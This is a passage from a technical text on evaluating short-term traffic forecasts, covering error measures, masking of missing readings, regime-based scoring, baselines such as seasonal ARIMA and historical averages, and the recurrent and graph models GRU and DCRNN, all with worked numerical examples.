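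*Traffic Queue Length and Pressure Estimation for Road Networks* (2019) compared a neural network with an older method for estimating the length of a queue at a traffic light. The network's estimate followed the true length visibly better, but its MAPE was 190.9%, against 53.4% for the older method. The network's MAPE was high because the true queue was close to zero for part of the time, while the network estimated about 20 metres. Researchers sometimes drop MAPE when their data has many quiet periods, as *LTV-CTDNet* (2026) did for vehicles turning at junctions.

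MAPE is also lopsided, because a forecast that is too low can't be more than 100% out, while one that is too high has no limit. Forecasting 62 mph when the road has jammed to 25 gives an error of 148%, but forecasting 25 when the road stays at 62 gives an error of 60%. This has some merit for speeds, since a missed jam is usually worse than a false one, but for flows it mostly favors forecasts that are too low at night.

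The choice of error measure can change which model scores better. On PEMS04, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues found that Chronos-2 had a lower MAE than the graph model STG-NCDE (18.83 vehicles against 19.21) but a higher MAPE (13.6% against 12.8%). This suggests that Chronos-2 did better at busy times and worse at quiet ones.

A steadier percentage divides the total error by the total of the true readings:

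WAPE = 100% × Σ |ŷ − y| / Σ y

For the six readings in the jam, WAPE is 111/251, or 44%. It equals MAE divided by the average reading, so it ranks models in the same order as MAE on any one set of readings. WAPE is useful for comparing roads with different amounts of traffic.

### Which readings count

A masked score leaves missing readings out of the average. It gives each reading a marker m, equal to 1 if the reading counts and 0 if it doesn't:

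masked MAE = Σ m |ŷ − y| / Σ m

Masked RMSE and MAPE work in the same way. The hard part is deciding when m should be 0. The common rule drops every true reading of exactly zero, and *GAS-PFN* (2026), which introduces a pre-trained traffic forecaster, defines the mask this way. The rule is sensible for speeds, but for flows it also drops real zeros from empty or closed roads, so a model that forecasts 300 vehicles on a closed road is not penalized. *STGAtt* (2025) argues for using the rule for flow because zeros often come from system errors or road closures, which would distort the score for normal traffic.

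In *DeCo*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead set m from a record of which readings are valid and keep the real zeros. They warn that their errors therefore aren't directly comparable with published ones.

Excluding zero readings from the score can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true flows in four night-time intervals are 0, 0, 4 and 6, all correctly measured. Model A forecasts 0, 0, 6 and 8, and model B forecasts 3, 3, 5 and 7. If all four readings count, A has an MAE of 1 and B has an MAE of 2. If the zeros are excluded, A's MAE is 2 and B's is 1.

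When a dataset has no record of which readings are valid, researchers can use neighbouring readings to judge whether a zero is a fault. *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026) treats a run of zeros as a dead sensor once the run reaches a set length. Raising that length from one 10-minute step to 20 steps lowered the share of flagged readings only from 19.6% to 16.1%, so most of the zeros there came from long outages and the exact cut-off mattered little. Rules about zeros miss other faults, and *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) notes that some faults in PeMS data appear as high or constant readings. A forecast that correctly predicts the traffic is then penalised for not matching the faulty reading.

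Scoring code can also go wrong after masking, because programs usually process the test data in batches and some average the batch scores instead of pooling the errors. If one batch has 100 valid readings with an average error of 2 mph and another has 10 with an average error of 6 mph, the pooled MAE is 2.4 mph, but the average of the two batch scores is 4 mph. Averaging RMSE over batches with equal numbers of valid readings gives too low a figure whenever the batch scores differ.

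Shao and colleagues count scoring code among the causes of the inconsistent published results described earlier. These inconsistencies can change the ranking of well-known models. On PEMS04, eight of the nine earlier papers in their comparison ranked DCRNN ahead of Graph WaveNet. When they ran both models with the same code, Graph WaveNet had a lower error, by 0.86 vehicles per five minutes.

### What one average hides

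Errors grow with the horizon, so the average error over all 12 steps is lower than the error at the hour mark. For DCRNN on PEMS-BAY, Martin and colleagues list a 12-step average of 1.59 mph, whereas the hour-ahead figure above is 2.07. A reader who took both for "the MAE on PEMS-BAY" would see a 23% improvement between two scores for the same model. A "60-minute" result can be either kind of score. In the audit by Martin and colleagues it is the error at the twelfth step alone, while *GAS-PFN* averages over every step up to the stated horizon.

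An average over all sensors can hide a group that a model forecasts poorly. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (2026) compares methods on networks that gain sensors from year to year. One method had a higher average error than a rival in every district when all sensors were included, but the lowest average error on newly added sensors in six districts. An operator who needs forecasts for newly installed detectors would therefore choose differently from one who looks only at the network average.

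Quiet hours lower the average error of speed forecasts in the same way. If a road has an average error of 6 mph during four peak hours and 1 mph during the other twenty, its daily MAE is 1.8 mph. Night-time flows are small, so even a poor model makes small absolute errors in flow then. MAE for flow therefore mostly reflects the busy hours, while MAPE mostly reflects the quiet ones. Reporting peak-hour errors separately avoids both problems.

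### Scores by traffic state

A more direct remedy is to group the forecasts by actual traffic conditions and score each group separately. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, did this for three pre-trained time-series models on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. They classed a forecast period as free-flowing if every true speed was above 55 mph, congested if every one was below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. They chose sensors from the 50 most often congested in each dataset so that there were enough jams to measure.

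On PEMS-BAY, the three models each had an hour-ahead MAE of about 3 mph overall, differing by less than 0.1 mph. The error was roughly 1.3 mph in free flow, between about 3 and 5 mph in congestion, and about 11 mph in transitions. Those figures imply that fewer than one in five periods was a transition, even at sensors chosen for their jams. None of the models was much use during transitions, when a driver or operator most needs a forecast. The models predate Chronos-2, so the errors of newer models may differ in size.

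The transition group includes roads that stayed at a steady 40 mph, which are congested but not changing. More importantly, the groups depend on the outcome, which is unknown when the forecast is made. A model that always forecast 15 mph would score very well in the congested group and very badly in free flow, so one group's score is meaningful only alongside the scores for the others.

Kralj and colleagues narrow the focus further, to sudden changes in speed. Their measure, sudden event prediction accuracy, counts an event when a sensor's speed differs by at least 20 mph from any reading in the previous hour. The forecast is right if it is within 10 mph of the true speed. After each event the sensor is ignored for six steps, so that one jam isn't counted several times. In the worked example, the fourth reading is an event, because 28 mph is more than 20 mph below the earlier 64. The forecast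 of 60 mph is more than 10 mph off, so the score is 0 out of 1.

One study used sudden changes to compare a model that links sensors with the same model without links. On PEMS-BAY, at an hour ahead, the two models' errors differed by an average of 0.32 mph at ordinary readings and 2.44 mph at sudden changes, where the linked model did better. An overall score would have shown almost none of the difference at sudden changes. But the measure covers only changes that happened, so it does not penalize a model for forecasting jams that never come.

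### Scoring jam warnings

A system that warns of traffic jams needs a score that counts false warnings. Each period falls into one of four groups: a jam with a warning (a hit), a jam without one (a miss), a warning without a jam (a false alarm), or neither.

Suppose a system checks one place during each of 1,000 half-hour periods, and a jam begins in 50 of them. The system warns of a jam 100 times and is right 40 times.

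- The hit rate is the share of jams that had a warning: 40/50, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of jam-free periods that had a warning: 60/950, or 6.3%.
- The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were wrong: 60/100, or 60%.

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio sound alike but differ here by a factor of ten. Because jams are rare, most warnings can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), a trial of roadside signs that lower the speed limit ahead of slow traffic, uses the ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false. It counts a sign posting 30 mph as a warning, and the warning is false if a driver passing under the sign then meets no traffic near that speed. Simple accuracy is the least informative measure, since a system that never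 warned anyone would be right in 95% of the periods.

A system usually calculates a probability and warns when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more jams but raises more false alarms, so a hit rate alone is a poor measure of quality. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) sets each system's threshold to give the same hit rate, then compares false alarms per station per day. This method also suits traffic. At the 6.3% rate above, a place checked every half hour would produce about three false alarms a day, and a control room watching 200 places would get about 600. The icing researchers count each half hour of a long false alarm separately. Counting the whole episode as one would give a lower figure, so the counting method needs to be stated.

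Lead time is the time between the first valid alert and the start of the event. If a jam begins at 7:40 and the system first warned of it at 7:15, the lead time is 25 minutes. Lead time varies from jam to jam, while the forecast horizon is fixed. Missed jams have no lead time and drop out of the average, so a system that catches one jam in ten, each 30 minutes early, has an average lead time of 30 minutes. Reports of average lead time should therefore include the hit rate.

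Navigation services apply a similar idea to travel times, and count how many trips had an ETA outside a set tolerance.

### Forecasts given as ranges

Some models forecast a range instead of a single value. An 80% range usually leaves a 10% chance, according to the model, that the speed will fall below it and a 10% chance that the speed will be above it. Coverage is the share of true readings that fall inside the ranges, and it should be close to 80%. Width is the average distance from the bottom of the range to the top. Narrower ranges are better as long as coverage stays close to 80%, since a model can get full coverage by always forecasting a range of 0 to 90 mph.

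Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues tested Chronos-2's 80% ranges, which should contain 80% of readings. On PEMS-BAY, the ranges averaged 4.8 mph wide and contained 77.9% of readings. On METR-LA, which covers Los Angeles, they averaged 12.3 mph wide but contained only 71.5%, so they were still too narrow.

Coverage is also an average, so like MAE it can hide poor performance in jams. If the forecast in the worked example had come with a range of 5 mph either side, the range would have contained all the free-flow readings but only the first two of the six in the jam, and overall coverage would still have been 96%. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in real forecasts. The models' ranges were meant to cover 90% of readings and came close in free flow, but during transitions on PEMS-BAY one model, Chronos-Bolt, covered only 54.9% at an hour ahead. They attribute this to the shape of the ranges.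 A road on the edge of breakdown will probably be either near 65 mph or near 18 in an hour, and the models centred their ranges between the two, at speeds that rarely last. Ranges made by drawing speeds from each sensor's own history, given its current speed, covered 81.7% of transitions.

The interval score combines coverage and width in one number, and lower is better. For an 80% range, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. A range of 50 to 66 mph scores 16 if the road stays clear and 16 + 10 × 25, or 266, if a jam slows traffic to 25 mph. A range of 20 to 66 mph scores 46 in both cases. The wide range has the lower expected score when the chance of that jam is above 12%.

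### Telling a real difference from luck

Good models often differ by only a few hundredths of a mph, and chance in training alone can produce gaps of that size. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order. A number called the seed sets both, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. Researchers therefore train several times and publish the mean and standard deviation. Yin and colleagues used three seeds. On PEMS04 flow, two of the networks they trained on past flow only, STAEformer and DecoupleST, had MAEs of 19.13 ± 0.06 and 19.10 ± 0.10, so their order could easily change in another run. Persistence and many pre-trained models always give the same forecast from the same data, so *LTV-CTDNet* gives five-seed means for the networks it trains and single values for the rest.

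The other source of luck is the choice of test days. A bad day raises every model's error, so it is fairer to compare two models on the same days. Suppose that over five days model A has daily MAEs of 1.8, 2.0, 3.1, 1.9 and 2.7 mph, and model B has 1.7, 1.9, 2.9, 1.8 and 2.6. B's average is 0.12 mph lower. If the two lists came from unrelated days, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.35, and the lead would look like noise. But B's error was lower every day, by 0.1 or 0.2 mph. A paired test uses these daily differences. The standard error of their average is 0.02, so B's lead is six times its standard error.

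The unit of comparison has to be a day or something similarly long. PEMS-BAY's test period has over three million readings, but they aren't independent, because neighbouring sensors and successive forecasts are affected by the same jam. Almost any difference would look significant in a test that treated them as independent. Yin and colleagues resample whole days from the test period at random with replacement, 10,000 times, using the same draw for every model, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling can't make up for a test as short as the 12 days of PEMS04, because every draw comes from those same days.

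When a paper gives no spread, readers can't tell whether a small difference between models is larger than the variation between training runs. Martin and colleagues ran ten seeds on their small non-traffic datasets but list a single value per model for traffic. On METR-LA, DCRNN, Graph WaveNet and a third graph model, MTGNN, have 12-step MAEs of 3.03, 3.03 and 3.05, which are too close to rank the models without knowing the spread.

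## Building the simple baselines

The simple methods in this section apply arithmetic or linear regression to one detector's past readings. Each worked example forecasts the flow past the same detector at 7:30 on a Tuesday from readings up to 7:00, a horizon of six five-minute steps. The figures are illustrative and given in vehicles per five minutes. The usual value is the detector's average for that time on earlier Tuesdays, and the departure is today's reading minus the usual value.

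| Time | Today | Usual value | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | 175 | 190 | −15 |
| 6:50 | 232 | 248 | −16 |
| 6:55 | 246 | 264 | −18 |
| 7:00 | 260 | 280 | −20 |
| 7:30 | to forecast | 350 | to forecast |

In the formulas, x(t) is the latest reading and x̂(t+h) is the forecast h steps ahead.

### Persistence and the repeated hour

Persistence repeats the latest reading:

x̂(t+h) = x(t)

If the latest reading is 260, persistence forecasts 260 for 7:30 and for every other time. Papers also call it "previous observation", "last observation" or "Historical Last". Its error is the amount traffic changes over the horizon. In *Modeling and Forecasting Vehicular Traffic Flow as a Seasonal ARIMA Process*, Williams and Hoel (2003) report the average change between successive 15-minute readings on two motorways, which is the average error of persistence 15 minutes ahead. It was 299 vehicles per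 hour on the M25 around London, about 10% of the mean flow, and 89 vehicles per hour per lane on Interstate 75 in Atlanta, or 8%.

*Scaled persistence* multiplies a smoothed recent level by a factor. Weather forecasters often use it, according to *On short-term traffic flow forecasting and its reliability* (2016), which applies it to the A25 motorway in northern France. One natural factor is the ratio of the usual values, here 350/280 = 1.25, which gives a forecast of 325.

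Another baseline copies the whole last hour in order, so that the forecast for 7:05 is the 6:05 reading and the forecast for 7:30 is the 6:30 reading, 175:

x̂(t+h) = x(t+h−12), for h from 1 to 12

The term "historical inertia" originally meant copying the most recent stretch of the input, as long as the forecast itself, unchanged. Cui, Xie and Zheng (2021), in *Historical Inertia*, proposed it for forecasts of up to 960 steps, where the copied stretch can include whole daily cycles. On readings from electricity transformers taken every 15 minutes, its mean squared error (on normalised data) was 1.668 for a 48-step forecast, which covers half a day and so uses night values to predict the daytime, and 0.423 for a 96-step forecast, which covers a full day.

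Traffic has no hourly cycle, so copying the last hour only makes every forecast an hour out of date. Persistence uses a more recent reading at every horizon below 60 minutes, so copying the last hour is a very easy baseline to beat.

Later papers use the name "historical inertia" loosely, though *HUTFormer* (2023) keeps the original meaning. *Dynamic Trend Fusion Module for Traffic Flow Prediction* (2025) describes it only as a model that uses "inertia and trends" in past data, which could mean persistence, the copied hour or an extrapolated trend. The published errors can help identify the procedure, because a copied hour has the same error at every horizon. In *STAEformer*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) report this pattern for historical inertia on METR-LA, with an MAE of 6.80 mph at 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The error of persistence grows with the horizon. For "Historical Last" on the San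 Diego part of LargeST, Liu and colleagues report an MAE of 33.6 vehicles at 45 minutes, 57.8 at 90 minutes and 101.7 at three hours.

Part of the 6.80 MAE may come from the zeros that mark missing readings in METR-LA. Copying one of these zeros as the forecast for a clear road produces an error of about 60 mph, so if this happened in 1% of forecasts, the MAE would rise by about 0.6 mph.

### Historical average

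The historical average has one entry for each five-minute slot of the week, or 2,016 per sensor. Each entry is the mean of the n training readings that fall in that slot:

u(slot) = (1/n) Σ x(t), over all t in that slot

If the training data contain four Tuesdays with 7:30 readings of 352, 340, 361 and 347, the forecast for 7:30 on a Tuesday is their mean, 350. A low reading at 7:00 today doesn't change the forecast, and neither does the horizon.

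Short datasets make these averages noisy. Rodrigues computed them from the training and validation data together, which cover 47 days in PEMS04, so each average uses six or seven readings. If a single day's reading typically differs from the true average by 30 vehicles, the mean of seven readings will typically be off by about 11. Holidays need a separate rule, and Rodrigues treated them as Sundays.

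### Autoregression, with and without the time of day

Autoregression forecasts a reading as a weighted sum of the sensor's own recent readings, with weights that a regression learns from the training data. With 12 past readings the formula is:

x̂(t+h) = c + φ₀x(t) + φ₁x(t−1) + … + φ₁₁x(t−11)

Suppose almost all the weight falls on the readings at 7:00 and 6:30, with c = 8 and weights of 1.6 and −0.64. The forecast for 7:30 is then 8 + 1.6 × 260 − 0.64 × 175 = 312. The negative weight makes the formula continue a recent rise or fall.

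A regression that predicts only the next step can produce longer forecasts if the forecaster feeds each prediction back in as input. Martin and colleagues expected a single linear model to do badly over 12 steps, so they fitted a separate regression for each sensor and horizon. For METR-LA that means 2,484 regressions with 13 coefficients each. Successive five-minute readings are nearly identical, so ordinary least squares can give them very large weights of opposite sign. *Ridge regression* prevents this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Martin and colleagues chose λ on the validation data.

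The weights are the same all day, and the formula includes no clock. At 8:30, with 420 vehicles now and 390 half an hour ago, it gives 430 for 9:00, even if traffic on this road always thins out after 8:30. The remedy is to add waves that repeat every day, called Fourier terms:

Σ [aₖ sin(2πks/288) + bₖ cos(2πks/288)], for k from 1 to K

Here s is the number of the target's five-minute slot, counted from midnight, so s is 90 for 7:30. With a single wave (K = 1), a = 30 and b = −50, the wave adds 47 vehicles at 7:30 and subtracts 42 at 19:00. The regression refits all the weights together. If the autoregressive part now gives 271 at 7:30, the forecast is 318. A single wave peaks only once a day, so a road with two rush hours needs at least the second pair of terms, which repeats every 12 hours.

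Fourier terms reduced Martin and colleagues' average error over 12 steps by 8% to 9% on the speed datasets, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, and by 20% to 22% on the four PEMS flow datasets. On PEMS04, the error fell from 27.8 to 22.0 vehicles. Giving each 15-minute slot of the day its own coefficient worked about as well. Both methods use the same daily pattern for every day of the week.

### ARIMA and the weekly cycle

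ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. An ARIMA(p, d, q) model differences the series d times, which means replacing readings with the changes between them. It then forecasts from p past values of the differenced series and q past forecast errors. Let B be the operator that shifts a series back one step, so that Bx(t) = x(t−1), and let ε(t) be the error of the one-step forecast for time t. The model is:

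φ(B)(1−B)ᵈx(t) = θ(B)ε(t)

φ and θ are polynomials in B that hold the weights. For ARIMA(1,1,1), the forecast one step ahead is:

x̂(t+1) = x(t) + φ[x(t) − x(t−1)] + θε(t)

Suppose φ = 0.8 and θ = −0.6, and the model had forecast 250 for 7:00. The last change was 14 and the last error was 10, so the next change is 0.8 × 14 − 0.6 × 10, or 5.2. Each later change is 0.8 times the one before. Adding the first six changes to 260 gives a forecast of 279 for 7:30. Further ahead, the forecast levels off at 286, well below the traffic expected as rush hour builds.

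Traffic engineers began using ARIMA in the late 1970s. According to *Annual Average Daily Traffic Forecasts in Hong Kong* (2001), Ahmed and Cook tested it on freeway volumes and occupancies in 1979, and it had smaller errors than a moving average and two kinds of exponential smoothing. In *Time Series Models for Freeway Incident Detection*, Ahmed and Cook (1980) then used an ARIMA(0,1,3) model to detect crashes. Its forecast is the last reading, corrected for the three latest errors. They flagged an incident when the actual occupancy was more than two standard errors from the forecast.

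ARIMA theory assumes that the differenced series is *stationary*, meaning that its average is the same at all times and the correlation between two readings depends only on the gap between them. Raw traffic flow isn't stationary, because its average is higher at 8:00 than at 3:00. Williams and Hoel point out that the change from one reading to the next isn't stationary either, because on average it is positive before the morning peak and negative after it. The difference between a reading and the one at the same time a week earlier doesn't have this pattern. They credit Okutani and Stephanedes with this point, made in 1984.

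Seasonal ARIMA therefore subtracts the reading from one season earlier. With a weekly season, S is 672 steps for 15-minute data and 2,016 for five-minute data. Williams and Hoel fitted several variants to freeway data, and a statistical criterion that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters consistently favoured one written (1,0,1)(0,1,1). Lippi, Bertini and Frasconi (2013), in *Short-Term Traffic Flow Forecasting*, give its formula, where the ψ and ω are weights and η(t) is again the one-step error:

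x(t) = x(t−S) + ψ[x(t−1) − x(t−S−1)] + η(t) + ω₁η(t−1) + ω_Sη(t−S) + ω₁ω_Sη(t−S−1)

The seasonal model can be rearranged into a simpler procedure. Let E(t) be a weighted average of the readings at the same time in all earlier weeks, with weights that shrink by a constant factor each week. If ω_S is −0.8, last week's reading has a weight of 0.2, the reading from the week before has 0.16, and so on. The seasonal model is then a small autoregressive model, with one error term, for the departures x(t) − E(t).

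Suppose E is 281 for 7:00 and 352 for 7:30, ψ = 0.95, ω₁ = −0.4, and the last error is −5. If the departure from E at 7:00 is −21, the departure one step ahead is 0.95 × (−21) + (−0.4) × (−5), or about −18. Each of the next five steps multiplies it by 0.95, which brings it to about −14. The forecast for 7:30 is therefore 352 − 14 = 338.

Holidays disturb the weekly difference. The differenced series looked clearly stationary on the M25, but less clearly so in Atlanta because the fitting period included Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. A holiday count 150 vehicles below normal, given a weight of 0.2, lowers the following week's starting point by 30.

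By 2013 there were many competing methods, including neural networks and *support vector regression*, which ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance when it fits a curve. Lippi and colleagues compared methods from different fields on the same public data. Seasonal ARIMA combined with a Kalman filter, which adjusts the model's weights after every new reading, was the most accurate. Their support vector regression, adapted to the weekly cycle, was highly competitive in the most congested periods.

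### Matching past days

Nearest-neighbour forecasting looks for past days on which the last hour resembled today's. It measures the distance to each past day j as the sum of squared differences over the input window, picks the k closest days, and averages what happened next:

x̂(t+h) = (1/k) Σ xⱼ(t+h), over the k closest days

This example uses only today's last three readings, 232, 246 and 260. Day A had 230, 249 and 258, so its distance from today, the sum of the squared differences, is 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. Day B had 228, 240 and 262, a distance of 56, and day C had 250, 262 and 285, a distance of 1,205. With k = 2, the forecast is the average of the 7:30 readings on the two closest days, A and B. If those readings were 328 and 340, the forecast is 334.

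Forecasting from similar past days needs no regression and can reproduce shapes that a linear formula can't, such as a sudden drop. But it needs a long archive, because rare days have few matches. *Traffic congestion and travel time prediction based on historical congestion maps* (2020) grouped 167 past days by their congestion patterns and tested the method on 56 others. The method beat the historical average at horizons below an hour, although the two were about equally good at predicting how congestion would spread.

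The method assumes that two days which look alike now will still look alike in an hour. *SIMBAD* (2026), which introduces a network that reuses past patterns, tested a version of this assumption. For each forecast, it measured how much the input hour differed from the same hour a week earlier, and did the same for the target hour. The two differences were clearly correlated on PEMS04, but the correlation was much weaker on METR-LA, so a close match there was a poorer guide to what would follow.

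### Historical average plus regression

The historical average ignores today's traffic, and autoregression ignores the calendar. Rodrigues combined them in three steps:

1. Subtract the usual value from each reading: d(t) = x(t) − u(t).
2. Regress the future departure on recent ones: d̂(t+h) = b₀d(t) + b₁d(t−1) + … + b₁₁d(t−11).
3. Add the usual value for the target time back: x̂(t+h) = u(t+h) + d̂(t+h).

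In the example, the last three departures are −20, −18 and −16. Suppose the regression gives them weights of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives the others no weight. The forecast departure is −9 − 3.6 − 1.6 = −14.2, so the forecast for 7:30 is 350 − 14.2, or about 336. The weights add up to less than 1 because departures tend to fade. At longer horizons the weights shrink further, and the forecast approaches the historical average.

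Subtracting the daily cycle first helps because a regression applies the same weights at every hour, while the relation between current flow and flow half an hour later changes through the day. On this road, flow usually grows by 25% between 7:00 and 7:30 but falls after the peak. No single set of weights fits both periods, and the daily swing is so large that a regression on raw readings mostly fits that swing. Departures from the cycle behave much more alike through the day. A road that is 20 vehicles below normal will probably be somewhat below normal in half an hour, whether it is 7:00 or 14:00.

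Rodrigues makes the same argument from time-series theory, where it is standard to make a series stationary before modelling it. He complains that many deep-learning papers on transport feed in raw, strongly non-stationary readings and focus on links between places, even though traffic at 8:00 on a Monday looks much the same every week. He doesn't claim that subtracting the weekly pattern makes the series fully stationary. If traffic is also growing from month to month, he suggests removing the trend or subtracting the value from a week earlier, as seasonal ARIMA does.

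On PEMS04, the historical average had an MAE of 26.3 vehicles over 12 steps, and adding the regression lowered it to 20.0. On the same dataset and split, both autoregressions by Martin and colleagues had higher errors, 27.8 without clock information and 22.0 with Fourier terms. The two teams ran different code, so small gaps mean little, but the ranking fits the argument. Computing the average and the regression takes seconds, and on several datasets the combined method's errors were close to those of neural networks from the same period.

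Rodrigues also tried dividing each departure by the usual spread for that slot, so that a departure of 20 counts for more at a quiet hour. This made no significant difference.

The method can forecast how an existing disturbance fades, but it can't warn of one that hasn't yet affected the sensor. Until a jam reaches the sensor, departures from the usual value are close to zero, so the forecast stays close to the usual value.

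### How papers weaken their baselines

The most common mistake is leaving out the weekly cycle. In the results that Rodrigues collected, ARIMA's hour-ahead MAE is 3.38 mph on PEMS-BAY and 6.90 mph on METR-LA. His historical average, which uses no live data, has errors of 2.58 and 4.19 mph. Seasonal ARIMA contains a running historical average, so it should not do that much worse than one. The ARIMA models in those comparisons almost certainly had no weekly term.

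Baselines can also be mislabelled. *Leveraging Multivariate Long-Term History Representation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists a "historical average" for PEMS-BAY with an MAE of 1.89 mph at 15 minutes, 2.50 at 30 and 3.31 at 60. A true weekly average has the same error at every horizon, so this baseline is probably an average of the last few readings, a mislabelling Rodrigues also found in other papers. Its 60-minute error is well above the 2.58 mph of Rodrigues's own historical average.

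Some baselines get less tuning, or less data, than the models they compete with. *Fast Temporal Wavelet Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives its linear regression the last five readings, while the graph models DCRNN and Graph WaveNet keep their original settings, which include a full hour of readings. Lippi and colleagues had complained of poor comparisons ten years earlier. One paper they cited compared support vector regression only with neural networks and did not explain how the networks' settings were chosen. Another used only a few test days and included no classical time-series method.

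Unequal information is harder to fix because the standard task causes some of it. A benchmark that allows only 12 past readings rules out seasonal ARIMA, which needs a reading from 2,016 steps earlier. Martin and colleagues kept their ARIMA models within the 12-reading limit and added Fourier terms for traffic because graph models usually receive the time of day as an extra input. Some networks, such as STID and D²STGNN, also receive the day of the week, which those Fourier terms don't cover. Chronos-2, the pre-trained model that Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues tested, received a full week of past readings for each forecast.

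A baseline can also use information that the learned models lack. The historical average plus regression uses the day of the week and a holiday rule, and many of the graph models it is compared with use neither. One of the 12 test days in PEMS04 is a public holiday, so the holiday rule could account for part of the baseline's good score there.

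## Building a learned model

The regressions in the previous section multiply past readings by fixed weights and add up the results. A neural network does this many times, passing each sum through a curved function before the next step. The curve lets the same drop in speed affect the forecast differently at 60 mph than at 30, which a single set of regression weights can't do. Every network in this section except the pre-trained model Chronos-2 takes the last 12 readings from each sensor, often with the time of day, and predicts the next 12. The designs differ mainly in how they combine readings over time and across sensors.

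### A recurrent network on one sensor

A recurrent network goes through the input window one reading at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A common version is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. At each step it combines the new reading x(t) with the previous state h(t−1):

- r = σ(W₁[x(t), h(t−1)] + b₁)
- u = σ(W₂[x(t), h(t−1)] + b₂)
- c = tanh(W₃[x(t), r ⊙ h(t−1)] + b₃)
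- h(t) = u ⊙ h(t−1) + (1 − u) ⊙ c

The W and b terms are weights learned in training. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The update gate u sets how much of the old state carries over to the new one. The reset gate r sets how much of the old state goes into c, the candidate for the new state.

Suppose the state is a single number, 0.5, and the speed is 40 mph on a road with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15. The normalised reading is −1. If training has produced the rule u = σ(x), the update gate is 0.27. With r = 0.5 and c = tanh(x + r × h), the candidate is tanh(−0.75), or −0.64. The new state is 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.73 × (−0.64), or −0.33, so one slow reading has replaced most of the old state. A reading of 70 mph would have given a gate of 0.73 and moved the state only to 0.59.

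After 12 readings, the state summarises the hour. A second GRU, the decoder, starts from that state and forecasts the next reading. It then uses each forecast as input for the next, until it has produced all 12. Many papers use a related network, the LSTM, which keeps a separate memory list alongside the hidden state.

A learned model usually uses the same weights for every sensor. The LSTM that Liu and colleagues tested on LargeST has about 98,000 weights whether it forecasts 716 sensors or 8,600. Sharing weights gives the network far more examples to learn from, but two sensors with the same readings at the same time of day then get the same forecast, even if traffic jams at only one of them every evening. A network that reads one sensor at a time also has no information about a jam wave approaching from downstream. Graph models were the first widely used way to include readings from neighbouring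 sensors.

### DCRNN: neighbours along the road

The diffusion convolutional recurrent neural network, DCRNN, is a GRU in which Li and colleagues replaced each multiplication by W with an operation that also brings in the neighbours' values. They called this operation diffusion convolution:

Σ [θₖ (D₁⁻¹W)ᵏ + φₖ (D₂⁻¹Wᵀ)ᵏ] X, for k from 0 to K−1

X holds the current values for all sensors, and W is now the adjacency matrix. D₁⁻¹W is W with each row divided by its total, so that the row adds up to 1. Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, and D₂ holds the row totals of Wᵀ. The entries of a rescaled row can be read as the probabilities that a random walker at one sensor will move to each sensor, and k is the number of moves. θ and φ are learned weights, the same at every sensor.

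Take again the sensors A, B and C from the road-graph example, with B 2 km beyond A and C another 1 km on. With σ² = 10 and a low cut-off, the adjacency weights are 0.67 from A to B, 0.41 from A to C and 0.90 from B to C. Row A adds up to 1.08, so its rescaled entries are 0.62 for B and 0.38 for C. Row B has only one entry, which becomes 1, and row C is empty. (The example leaves out each sensor's link to itself.)

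A queue is growing back from C. The speeds are 60 mph at A, 40 at B and 20 at C. Normalising with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 turns these into 1, −1 and −3. The output below uses a weight of 0.7 on the sensor's own value, 0.3 on the one-move downstream average, and zero on everything else.

| Sensor | Own value | Downstream average | Upstream average | Output | Output in mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
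| A | 1 | −1.76 | 0 | 0.17 | 52 |
| B | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.6 | 34 |
| C | −3 | 0 | −0.38 | −2.1 | 29 |

A's downstream average is 0.62 × (−1) + 0.38 × (−3), or −1.76. Traffic at A is still moving at 60 mph, but the queue ahead has already lowered the output to 52. Sensor C has no sensor beyond it, so the missing neighbour counts as average traffic and pulls C's output upwards. This unwanted effect occurs at the edge of any sensor map.

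The walk along the direction of travel collects readings from downstream, where jam waves come from, and the reverse walk collects readings from upstream, which are more useful in free flow. Li and colleagues set K to 3, so information can cross two links in one operation. When they tried an undirected map, in which a link has the same weight both ways, the hour-ahead MAE on METR-LA rose from 3.60 to 3.81 mph. The operation takes little computation when the map is sparse, because the computation grows with the number of links. METR-LA has 1,515 links out of nearly 43,000 possible pairs.

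The full DCRNN has an encoder that processes the past hour of data and a decoder that produces the forecasts. Each has two recurrent layers, and each layer's state holds 64 numbers per sensor.

The k = 0 term gives a sensor's own value a separate weight, which some graph models lack. T-GCN, for example, averages each sensor with its neighbours before it applies any weights. Martin and colleagues tested the effect of omitting this separate weight on 50 simulated sensors, where each reading depended on the sensor's own last reading and on its neighbours' readings one to ten steps earlier. They scored each model by the share it achieved of the largest possible improvement over ARIMA from using neighbours. Averaged over the ten delays, DCRNN scored 82%, while T-GCN did much worse than ARIMA and scored −133%. Giving T-GCN a separate weight for the sensor's own value raised its score to 84%. Traffic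 models have to capture such delayed effects because jam waves also take time to reach a sensor's neighbours.

### Graph WaveNet: learned links and no recurrence

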